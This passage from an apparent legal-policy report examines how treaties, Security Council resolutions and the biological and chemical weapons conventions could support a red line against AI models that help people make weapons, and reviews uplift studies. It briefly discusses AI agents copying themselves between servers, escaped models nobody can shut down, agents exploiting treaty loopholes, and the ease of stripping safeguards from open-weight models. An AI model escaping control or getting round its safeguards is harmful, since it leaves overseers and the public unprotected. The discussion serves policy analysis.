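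The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had not joined. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against other states and prevails over conflicting treaties. The draft therefore invokes self-defence, which the Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and while many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, far fewer accept it against a danger that might arise years later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future weapons programme, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents, but these only show that states are willing to take such action,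 not that it is lawful.

If the older no-harm rule covers AI, it could give the parties a legal claim against the country outside the treaty, though it would not make the bombing lawful. A government that lets a company train an uncontrollable system without precautions would breach a duty it owes regardless of the treaty. A country injured by that breach could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement. The treaty might help show which precautions other governments consider reasonable, but the country outside would owe only reasonable care, not compliance with the full ban.

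States that consent to a treaty can usually leave it. Under MIRI's draft, a party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. These terms are stricter than those of the CWC, which requires 90 days' notice. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have a reason to keep its chips, and if it did, the other parties would have to decide whether to use force.

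Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They may now use anti-personnel mines, but the principle of distinction still forbids them to direct mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately. A country that leaves the NPT faces no comparable general rule against building a nuclear bomb. Similarly, a country that left an AI treaty based on consent alone would be free to resume the banned work. If the treaty rested on a prior duty to protect people from dangerous AI, that duty would still restrain the country somewhat.

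The wording of a ban can also cause disputes. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. It avoids part of this problem by using numerical limits. Any unauthorised development that exceeds them would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The negotiators of the environmental modification convention also tried to prevent disputes, by recording an understanding that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means months, or roughly a season.

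No numerical test can determine whether research "would materially advance toward" superintelligence. Suppose a company develops better ways for fairly weak AI agents to copy themselves between servers. A government that wants to allow the work could argue that such agents could never destroy humanity, and that the preamble mentions no lesser danger. Lawyers interpreting a treaty consider other rules that bind the parties as well as the preamble. If the preamble cited the duties to protect life and prevent cross-border harm, another government could argue more strongly that the treaty covers agents that could disable a hospital and that nobody could shut down.

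Those references could also weaken the ban, because a government might argue that carefully licensing the research would satisfy the duty to prevent harm. To rule out that argument, the drafters would have to state clearly that the treaty goes beyond existing duties.

Somebody must also have the authority to decide such disputes. Scher and colleagues give it to a council whose first members would be the United States and China, and which acts only by consensus, so it could not resolve a dispute between those two. The book's version has a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and decides most matters by majority. That would make decisions easier to reach, but the United States and China would be less likely to accept the arrangement. *Treaty-Following AI* also raises the concern that AI agents might exploit loopholes in an agreement, with or without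 orders from a government.

### A decision by the Security Council

The Security Council can bind countries that have not agreed to a ban. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may determine that something threatens international peace and then order measures, with or without force. All 193 UN members must carry out its binding decisions, which prevail over their other treaty obligations. No member can withdraw from a particular decision. The Council does not have to find that anyone has broken an existing rule, so a ban it imposes relies less on existing law than any of the arguments considered so far.

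The Security Council can bind a state without its consent, as it did with North Korea. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In Resolution 1718, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and comply with the obligations of the treaty it had left. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for measures against a country that withdraws from an AI agreement, but acknowledge that it did not stop North Korea's programme.

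Loss of control over AI could plausibly qualify as a threat to peace. The Charter does not define the term, and the Council has applied it to dangers that no government intended. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although that resolution mainly urged states to help rather than ordering them to. An AI model that was disabling power grids in several countries would fit the term at least as easily. The Council would find it harder to apply the term to a model that might escape in a few years, but it has repeatedly treated the spread of weapons as a threat, and that danger also lies largely in the future.

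The Council's authority to impose a general and permanent ban is more controversial. Its traditional task is to respond to particular crises. But in 2001 it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and in 2004, in Resolution 1540, it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. These duties apply to every country and have no end date, so they resemble legislation. India and Pakistan were among the countries that objected to the Council acting as a lawmaker in the 2004 debate. Their objection was serious, because the Council's 15 members were making rules for countries that had never had a chance to accept or reject them.

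Defenders reply that the Charter lists examples of measures and does not forbid general ones. The appeals chamber of the UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia took a similar view of the list in 1995, when it upheld the Council's power to create the tribunal. It added that the Council's powers have limits. States have largely accepted both resolutions in practice. Pakistan, which was then on the Council, voted for the second despite its objections.

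The objection applies much less to an emergency than to a permanent red line. In the escaped-model case, the Council could order every country to find and shut down copies of that model, which would be an ordinary response to a crisis. A worldwide limit on training would be legislation that restricts a large industry before any specific attack or accident. The Council could make such a limit more acceptable by setting an end date and asking states to negotiate a treaty in the meantime. It could also cite states' existing duties to protect life and prevent harm abroad, so that the resolution appears to specify those duties rather than invent new ones.

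The veto is a greater obstacle. A binding resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. A permanent member may vote on a Chapter VII measure even when its own conduct is at issue, so the United States and China could each prevent a ban from applying to their own AI companies. The Council would be most useful after those two had agreed on a red line and wanted to extend it to everyone else. Even then, Russia, Britain or France could still veto the resolution, and the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft would not change that.

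Once the Council had adopted a ban without an end date, the veto would also protect it. The United States could not withdraw as it could from a treaty, and China could veto any repeal. But either country could veto sanctions against itself for breaking the ban. A permanent member can weaken enforcement against other countries too, as Russia did in 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

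## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties already forbid

Supporters of a red line on AI that helps people make weapons can start from two treaties that the United States, China and most other states have already joined. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. Both apply to weapons made with the help of AI. It is much less clear that they forbid a company to supply the AI, and their wording differs on this point.

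### Weapons defined by purpose

Both treaties use the general purpose criterion, which forbids agents or chemicals by their purpose rather than by a closed list. Under BWC Article I, a state may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things produce) if their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory can keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to test vaccines, but a state that grew tonnes of it without any medical need would be in breach. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains that Article I does not mention the use of such weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited.

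CWC Article II similarly counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, medicine and research, and the type and quantity must fit that purpose. Chlorine kept at a waterworks to treat water is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon if somebody intends to release it into a crowd. The CWC's lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection.

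Both treaties are hard to evade with new technology. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it treats a pathogen designed with AI like any other. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at Cambridge, concludes that the use of AI is "immaterial" to whether the treaties apply. She mentions a 2022 paper in which a drug-discovery model predicted toxic molecules. A list written in 1993 could not have named molecules nobody had thought of, but under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any of them would be a chemical weapon if somebody made it to poison people.

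Bijl, Cürük and Ding reach the same conclusion about AI-designed pathogens in *The INTENT Framework*. But they regard the difficulty of proving intent as the BWC's critical weakness, because the same organisms and equipment serve peaceful research.

An AI model falls outside both treaties' definitions of a weapon. The BWC covers equipment only if it is "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in armed conflict. A sprayer built to spread a pathogen would qualify, but a general-purpose model would not, because it isn't designed to use pathogens. The CWC covers equipment only if it is specifically designed for use directly in connection with chemical munitions. A company that releases a model is therefore not transferring a weapon under either treaty, even if the model can explain how to make one. Releasing the model might still count as assisting somebody.

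### Whom a state may not assist

Both treaties forbid assistance in almost the same words, except for the words about who receives it.

| | BWC, Article III | CWC, Article I(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | States that are parties | States that are parties |
| What they may not do | "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" |
| Whom they may not help | "any State, group of States or international organisations" | "anyone" |
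| With what | Manufacturing or otherwise acquiring biological weapons | Anything the CWC forbids a state to do, including development and use |

BWC Article III also forbids states to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Read literally, the article bars a government from giving a private group a culture of a pathogen for use as a weapon, but not from teaching the group to grow one. *Biological Weapons*, published by UNRCPD, a UN disarmament centre, paraphrases the article as a ban on assisting "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording.

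Other rules forbid most of what this loophole would let a government do. But the loophole makes Article III a poor basis for a red line in the weapons-help case, where a private group receives the help.

The CWC has no such loophole. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes the clause as a ban on aiding prohibited activity by individuals, groups or another state. The words "in any way" suggest that help need not consist of materials, so answers from an AI model could count. The group need not have produced anything yet, since developing a chemical weapon is itself prohibited. Toxins fall under both treaties, so an advocate could use the CWC's stronger clause for them too.

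But both clauses bind only states, and in the weapons-help case a company supplied the model. If a government laboratory had released the model, or officials had instructed the company to release it, the state itself would be the supplier. Here the government only allowed the release, which is difficult to call assistance if officials knew nothing about the group.

### Laws that states must pass for companies

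The treaties bind companies indirectly, by requiring states to pass laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do, and to make it a crime. Article I forbids states to assist anyone with a chemical weapon, so a company's home state must forbid the company to give such assistance, wherever the recipient is. This is the closest that existing law comes to a red line against AI companies assisting with chemical weapons.

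States have followed the treaty's wording quite closely. Pakistan's ordinance, in a copy posted by Derechos Human Rights, forbids anyone to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, any other person" to do what the CWC prohibits. American law also forbids assisting a chemical weapons offence "in any way", but only if the person acts knowingly, a condition the treaty's clause does not state.

BWC Article IV is looser. A party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not mention assistance. If the company and the group are in the same country, the government must still prevent the weapon's development, and regulating the model may be one of the necessary measures. If the group is abroad, the duty to prevent the weapon's development falls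 on the state where the group is working, which probably has no authority over the company. The company's home state could regulate the company, but on a literal reading Article IV does not require it to.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* largely closes this gap. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII, so it also binds the few UN members that never joined the BWC or CWC. Three of its requirements bear on AI:

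- States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This covers the teaching that BWC Article III leaves out.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make or acquire these weapons, to attempt it, or to take part as accomplices, assist or finance it.
- They must establish domestic controls, including export controls, over related materials.

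The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority in the activities concerned. This covers the private group and normally the AI company too. The group's motive is not decisive, because the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist" (Datan 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*). A state therefore needs a law that makes it an offence for a company to assist the group, whichever of the three kinds of weapon is involved and whichever country the group is in.

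The requirement on related materials extends to technology that could be used to design or develop the weapons, which seems to describe a sufficiently capable model. But it covers only technology that is already subject to relevant treaties and arrangements or that a state has put on its own control list. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) explains that states rely in practice on the lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, and that transfers of controlled software and technology have grown. The group's technology controls do not apply to information in the public domain, so a company could argue that a model anyone can download is exempt.

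A government can add AI models to its national export control list. In January 2025 the United States announced controls on exporting the numerical parameters, or weights, of the most advanced models. These controls did not cover openly published weights, and in May the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

### What a supplier has to know

Neither assistance clause specifies what the helper must know or intend. If knowledge did not matter, a library would be assisting a poisoner who borrowed a chemistry textbook. States cannot have meant that, so the clauses must require some knowledge, but they do not specify how much.

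The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines copied the CWC's clause on assisting anyone. When Australia joined the ban, it declared that it understood "assist" to mean "actual and direct physical participation". No AI model could assist anyone in that sense. But Australia was mainly concerned about joint military operations with countries that still used mines, and it did not make this declaration about chemical weapons.

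In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large quantities of an industrial chemical, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what the chemical was for. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent. Van Anraat had one customer and knew its purpose, but a company that releases an AI model to the public may have hundreds of millions of users and know almost nothing about most of them.

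A closer parallel is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting Islamic State use their platforms. The US Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the companies knew the group was among their users, but held unanimously that the relatives had no claim for aiding and abetting, because the companies had treated the group like everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. This was a civil case under an American statute and does not bind anyone interpreting the CWC, though an AI company would cite it.

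A company can be almost certain that somebody will misuse its product without knowing who. Suppose a model has 200 million users, and one in every 50 million wants help with a weapon. The company should expect about four such users, and can be 98 per cent sure there is at least one. That knowledge would probably not be enough for liability under the reasoning in *Taamneh*. The result should be different if staff see that a particular user is developing a chemical weapon and leave the account open. The company would then resemble van Anraat, and a law that properly implemented the CWC should treat its conduct as a crime.

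The weapons-help case lies between these situations. The company did not know about the group, but it may have known that its model could give material help and that users could remove the model's safeguards. How much it knew depends on the evidence of uplift.

### The evidence of uplift

The most rigorous public evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together modelled making a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

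| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group also tended to get further, with a larger share of it completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

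SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, which suggests that participants were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. The trial's results may therefore become outdated as models improve, because better models could help a novice who failed because the answers were wrong, even if they may do little for one who cannot handle the equipment.

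A company that released a model in mid-2025 could reasonably cite the trial if accused of knowingly helping novices. But the trial did not test later models, and the leading companies had already become more cautious. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. It adds that experts averaged 22 per cent on a test of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions in virology, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The trial is a reason not to read too much into such scores, however, since models that do well on written questions may still be of limited use to a novice in a laboratory.

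Anthropic went further in June 2026, in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The first statement is strong evidence of what Anthropic knew about the model's abilities. Because it concerns capable, well-funded groups using a version without safeguards, it would matter most if the group in the weapons-help case had money and expertise and could get past those safeguards.

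Outside experts have also warned companies. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). One of them, David Relman of Stanford, thought the safeguards a company added after his tests were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. If so, the models give no uplift, because uplift means help beyond what is available elsewhere. The reply is weaker where a model combines scattered information, corrects a user's mistakes or volunteers ideas, as Relman said one chatbot did.

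Comparing a new AI model only with an existing one can also hide a growing risk. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection had ten novices use it to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, while ten others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to establish that, and none of them worked without AI, so the study could at most show that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers. If every new model were 10 per cent more helpful than the last, each company could call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the help would have more than doubled.

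Safeguards complicate the question of knowledge, because a company may know that its model is dangerous without them and sincerely expect them to work. That defence is difficult to make for models with openly published weights. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards from such models was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and that developers can no longer enforce them after release. She also stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* similarly expected harm to rise less than laboratory performance. They associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

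The evidence better supports a claim that companies and governments should have foreseen a risk than a claim that a company knowingly helped a particular group. It is therefore more useful under BWC Article IV, which requires states to prevent biological weapons, than under the clauses on assistance. A government that had read the companies' own warnings and still did nothing to supervise those companies would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures, at least against groups on its own territory. But Article IV does not specify the measures, and a government could choose to screen orders for synthetic DNA and leave the models unregulated.

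### What the treaties miss

The largest gap is general-purpose models that companies release for lawful ends. Whether the treaties prohibit a biological agent or chemical depends on its purpose, and a model that helps students and chemists has a peaceful one. The Beijing scientists' red line depends instead on whether a system substantially increases people's ability to design weapons, whatever its developer intended. Neither treaty limits how much a released model may increase that ability, or requires companies to test for it before release. A state can satisfy CWC Article VII by making knowing assistance a crime, even if its companies release models whose abilities nobody has checked.

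Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, fall outside both treaties, and Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning them, but states never concluded one. The best available instrument is the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, which requires its parties to criminalise making or possessing radioactive devices with intent to kill, injure or cause substantial damage. It also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, if they either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the offence. This provision does not cover a company that has never heard of the group.

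The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a gap much like the one in BWC Article III. The five recognised nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but the ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons forbids assisting "anyone", but it does not bind the home states of the leading AI companies. Resolution 1540 still requires the United States and China to have laws against helping a private group build a nuclear weapon. Those laws would apply to a company that knew about the group, but probably not to one that had simply released its model to the public.

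## Whether those treaties could take in a red line on AI weapons help

Neither the BWC nor the CWC clearly forbids a company from releasing a general-purpose AI model that turns out to help people make weapons. The parties could try to close this gap without a separate AI treaty. They could agree on a broader reading of the existing text, advise each other on national laws, amend the text, or add a protocol (a supplementary treaty).

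| Route | Who has to agree | What it could say about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding at a BWC review conference | In practice, every party present | States must control the release of models that materially help people make biological weapons |
| Decision of the CWC's parties | Everyone if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting for or against | Supplying such a model can count as assistance with chemical weapons |
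| Guidance on national laws | The same as above, but governments have less reason to object | Recommended rules on testing, user checks and reporting |
| Amendment | BWC: a majority of parties, and it binds only those that accept it. CWC: a majority of all parties with none against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | A new prohibition on releasing such models |
| Protocol | The states that negotiate it, and it binds only those that ratify it | A prohibition, with testing and inspections |

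### Agreeing on what the text means

The BWC's parties hold a review conference about every five years and have used these meetings to settle doubts about the treaty. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to explicitly forbid the use of biological weapons. That year's conference instead declared that their use is effectively a violation of Article I. Review conferences have also described Article III as broad enough to cover subnational recipients, though it is unclear whether they meant this to apply to the ban on assistance or only to the ban on transfers.

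Such an understanding does not change the treaty's wording, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account what the parties later agree about its meaning. Article IV, which requires "any necessary measures" to prevent biological weapons, is the most suitable provision for AI. A conference could declare that these measures now include controls on models that materially help people make such weapons. A government that had joined the consensus could hardly claim later that it was free to leave those models unregulated. However, a single government can prevent consensus.

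The CWC's parties can outvote an opponent, as they did in December 2021. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but the parties decided that this does not include spraying aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Russian forces had pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 participating states. Of these, 85 voted in favour, 10 voted against, including Russia, and 33 abstained. Abstentions do not count, so 20 votes in favour would have been enough to outvote the ten against.

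A decision on AI could similarly state when supplying a model counts as assistance, and governments would then have to reflect that in the laws the CWC requires. However, a decision passed by vote has less legal weight than one adopted by consensus. In a 2014 case about whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions adopted without Japan's support as an agreed interpretation of the whaling convention. If the United States or China voted against a decision on AI models, it could use the same argument, which would leave the matter unsettled for many of the leading AI companies.

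### Guidance, amendments and a protocol

Guidance on national laws is less controversial, because no government has to accept that the treaty already requires anything. The BWC Working Group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the BWC in Geneva, and its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) already includes a weak version of such guidance. The draft would encourage states to update their laws on materials and technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses. States would also take their national circumstances into account when developing measures against the misuse of biology through "emerging and converging technologies". The draft's recommendations on science and on national laws do not name AI.

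Experts suggested more specific steps in *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Cassidy Nelson wanted voluntary codes of conduct to cover AI professionals, particularly when they train and release models for biology. Geoffrey Otim proposed a common framework for AI tools that design biological systems, with safety filters, stricter access controls for riskier tools, guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and audits. These proposals would regulate AI under the BWC only in a loose sense, because Nelson's codes would be voluntary and Otim wrote of guidelines and expectations rather than legal duties.

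An amendment could create a real prohibition. The BWC has 189 parties, so 95 would have to accept a change before it took effect, and it would bind only those that accepted it. The CWC's rule is stricter, because a single vote against defeats an amendment. The CWC has an easier procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which the parties used to add a new group of nerve agents to the lists of chemicals in 2020. That procedure would not help here, because the lists cover chemicals, not AI models.

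The parties to the BWC have tried to negotiate a protocol before. In 1994 they set up a group to draft binding measures for checking compliance. By the spring of 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new organisation would have run the system. In July the United States said it could not support the text even with changes, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks then stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

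An AI company could raise the same objection about trade secrets, but it would have a weaker case than a drug manufacturer. Evaluators can often test a model by asking it questions, without taking a copy or learning how the company trained it. Cheating is also harder if the rule covers only models released to the public, because other governments can obtain and test the same model. A protocol on released models might therefore be easier to verify than the one that failed in 2001. It would still need the support of the countries where the companies are based.

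### The chemical weapons body's report on AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the CWC. At its annual conference in November 2025, *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) called on behalf of civil society for proactive measures against AI-driven threats. The OPCW had already asked 15 experts from 14 countries to study the subject. They worked through 2025 and published their findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026).

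The experts took misuse seriously. Making a chemical warfare agent has traditionally required practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment. AI programs can now suggest a sequence of reactions, choose reagents and improve the conditions, which lowers the technical barrier and saves time. Some vendors offer these programs with little or no check on users. Commercial laboratories also let customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment. If someone used both, authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might see only part of the activity.

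The OPCW report discusses three safeguards that vendors could adopt: checking users' identity and purpose, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Together these resemble what a red line would require. But the report presents them as possible measures drawn from other research, and none of its 16 recommendations places a duty on developers. The closest are for the OPCW to keep a list of vendors and make them aware of the risks, and to develop warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use.

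The experts also state that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they think it could contribute to certification standards. Their silence on binding duties should not be read as a rejection. The group assessed AI from a purely scientific and technical perspective and left political considerations to the director-general and the parties, according to the OPCW's slides on the study, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties could still give the OPCW a mandate or agree among themselves on duties for developers.

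### The biological weapons talks and the American proposal

The 2022 review conference of the BWC set up the working group, gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. At the group's February 2026 session, the share of the text that delegations had provisionally accepted rose from about 60 to 75 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the share had reached 93.5 per cent by the end of August.

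That figure overstates how close the group was to success. Delegations accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole text, and if they do not, those paragraphs bind nobody. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the remaining disputes included trade restrictions and the role of consensus. The group scheduled its last five days for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

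The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, as a sign that governance was falling behind. But the package before the delegations would mostly create procedures, such as a body of scientific advisers and another working group on verification. Nelson wanted the advisers to take AI and the life sciences as their first broad theme. The working group would develop ways to check compliance and would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

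In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The system would detect whether states were making biological weapons. It would not restrict what AI companies may release. Nelson suggested a similar idea in a UNIDIR publication, proposing a trial in which AI would search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated breach.

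A country can support AI verification and still oppose a red line on AI. American positions in the working group suggest how this could happen. In February, according to CBW Events, the United States wanted verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, which prohibit biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Under the American approach, the new system would not check compliance with Article III on assistance or Article IV on national measures, the articles a red line on AI would rely on.

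### Rewriting the definition of a biological weapon

Two papers written for a 2025 competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, disagree on whether the BWC needs a new definition. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue that it does. They worry about microbes that eat through steel or concrete, and about hackers who alter the instructions sent to a DNA synthesis company so that its machines make DNA that codes for a toxin. They would expand the definition to include "digital systems, computer code, or other means of delivery" designed to enable the production or use of biological agents for hostile purposes.

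The proposed definition would probably not cover AI help with weapons, even though it mentions computer code, because it keeps the word "designed", which already excludes general-purpose models from the treaty's clause on equipment. It fits a program someone wrote to sabotage a DNA synthesiser much better than it fits a chatbot.

A new definition could also weaken the existing treaty. If states said they had to add computer code, a government accused of an earlier violation could argue that the original treaty had not covered it. Borkar and colleagues propose limiting this risk by having a review conference or special meeting affirm an expanded understanding of the treaty. But their wording adds so much, including attacks that interrupt vaccine supplies, that many governments would probably see it as an amendment.

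Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition but make it easier to apply. They propose that investigators, who can rarely prove what a laboratory intends, score it from 1 to 4 on each of four things they can observe: the technical risk of its work, the quality of its management, signs of negligence, and its openness. The average score places the laboratory in one of four tiers. Investigators could give a poor score without directly accusing a government of making weapons, which might make inspections more acceptable.

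The method was designed for biological facilities, but regulators could adapt it to AI developers. They might ask how much a model helps with weapons, whether senior managers oversee its release, whether the company tested it, and whether outsiders may check the results. But a red line would need a limit on technical risk that no other score could outweigh, so regulators should not average the scores. A company whose model was extremely dangerous could score 4 for technical risk, 1 for management, 1 for negligence and 2 for openness. Its average would be 2, which in the paper's scheme describes work that is probably peaceful but falls short of accepted standards.

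The paper against redefinition is the more accurate of the two about what is missing. The BWC's definition already covers any pathogen the private group might make, but it is unclear what a government must do about the company that helped.

### Advantages and obstacles

The main reason to use the existing treaties is their membership. The CWC has 193 parties and the BWC almost as many, including the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia. A new AI treaty would start with none, and the governments that matter most might never join. The parties also already agree that nobody should have chemical or biological weapons. Supporters of a red line would only have to persuade them that some models make a recognised crime easier to commit, not that AI is dangerous in general.

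The working group's record also gives little reason to expect that supporters could avoid a long negotiation. After more than 50 days of meetings, delegations were still arguing over whether to "acknowledge" or "take note" of a set of voluntary guidelines for scientists. Nelson pointed out that developers update AI models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. If the 2027 conference does not agree on an understanding about AI, the next regular opportunity will be in 2032.

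Enforcement is another problem. The BWC has no inspectors, and the draft report would raise its permanent support staff only from four to seven. The OPCW's inspectors are trained to examine chemicals and factories. Its expert group recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers to help the organisation use AI well, but testing whether a model gives uplift is a different and harder job, because it means asking the model dangerous questions and judging whether the answers would work. This is a serious weakness in any plan for international inspections. It matters less for an understanding that governments enforce at home, since they could give the work to national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

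The general purpose criterion poses a deeper difficulty because it judges items by their purpose, while a red line would have to judge a model by what it enables people to do. Governments already struggle to apply the existing test. In the 1990s, Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues recount that the parties then disagreed about whether insects could be biological weapons, and Denmark and the Netherlands said the BWC did not cover them.

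Many developing countries would also object out of concern for their access to biotechnology. BWC Article X gives states a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and several review conferences have added that states should not use Article III to restrict such transfers. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biotechnology, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. CBW Events called this probably the most challenging issue in the working group. A rule that kept the most capable models from users who had not been vetted could look like another export refusal, especially if companies in rich countries did the vetting.

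Nelson's advice suggests a possible compromise. She wanted states to treat cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance under Article X, partly because this carries less risk than publishing sensitive models for anyone to download. Scientists in poorer countries could use the models, and the supplier could still see who was using them and what they were asking for. This would work only if the criteria for access were the same everywhere and somebody paid for it.

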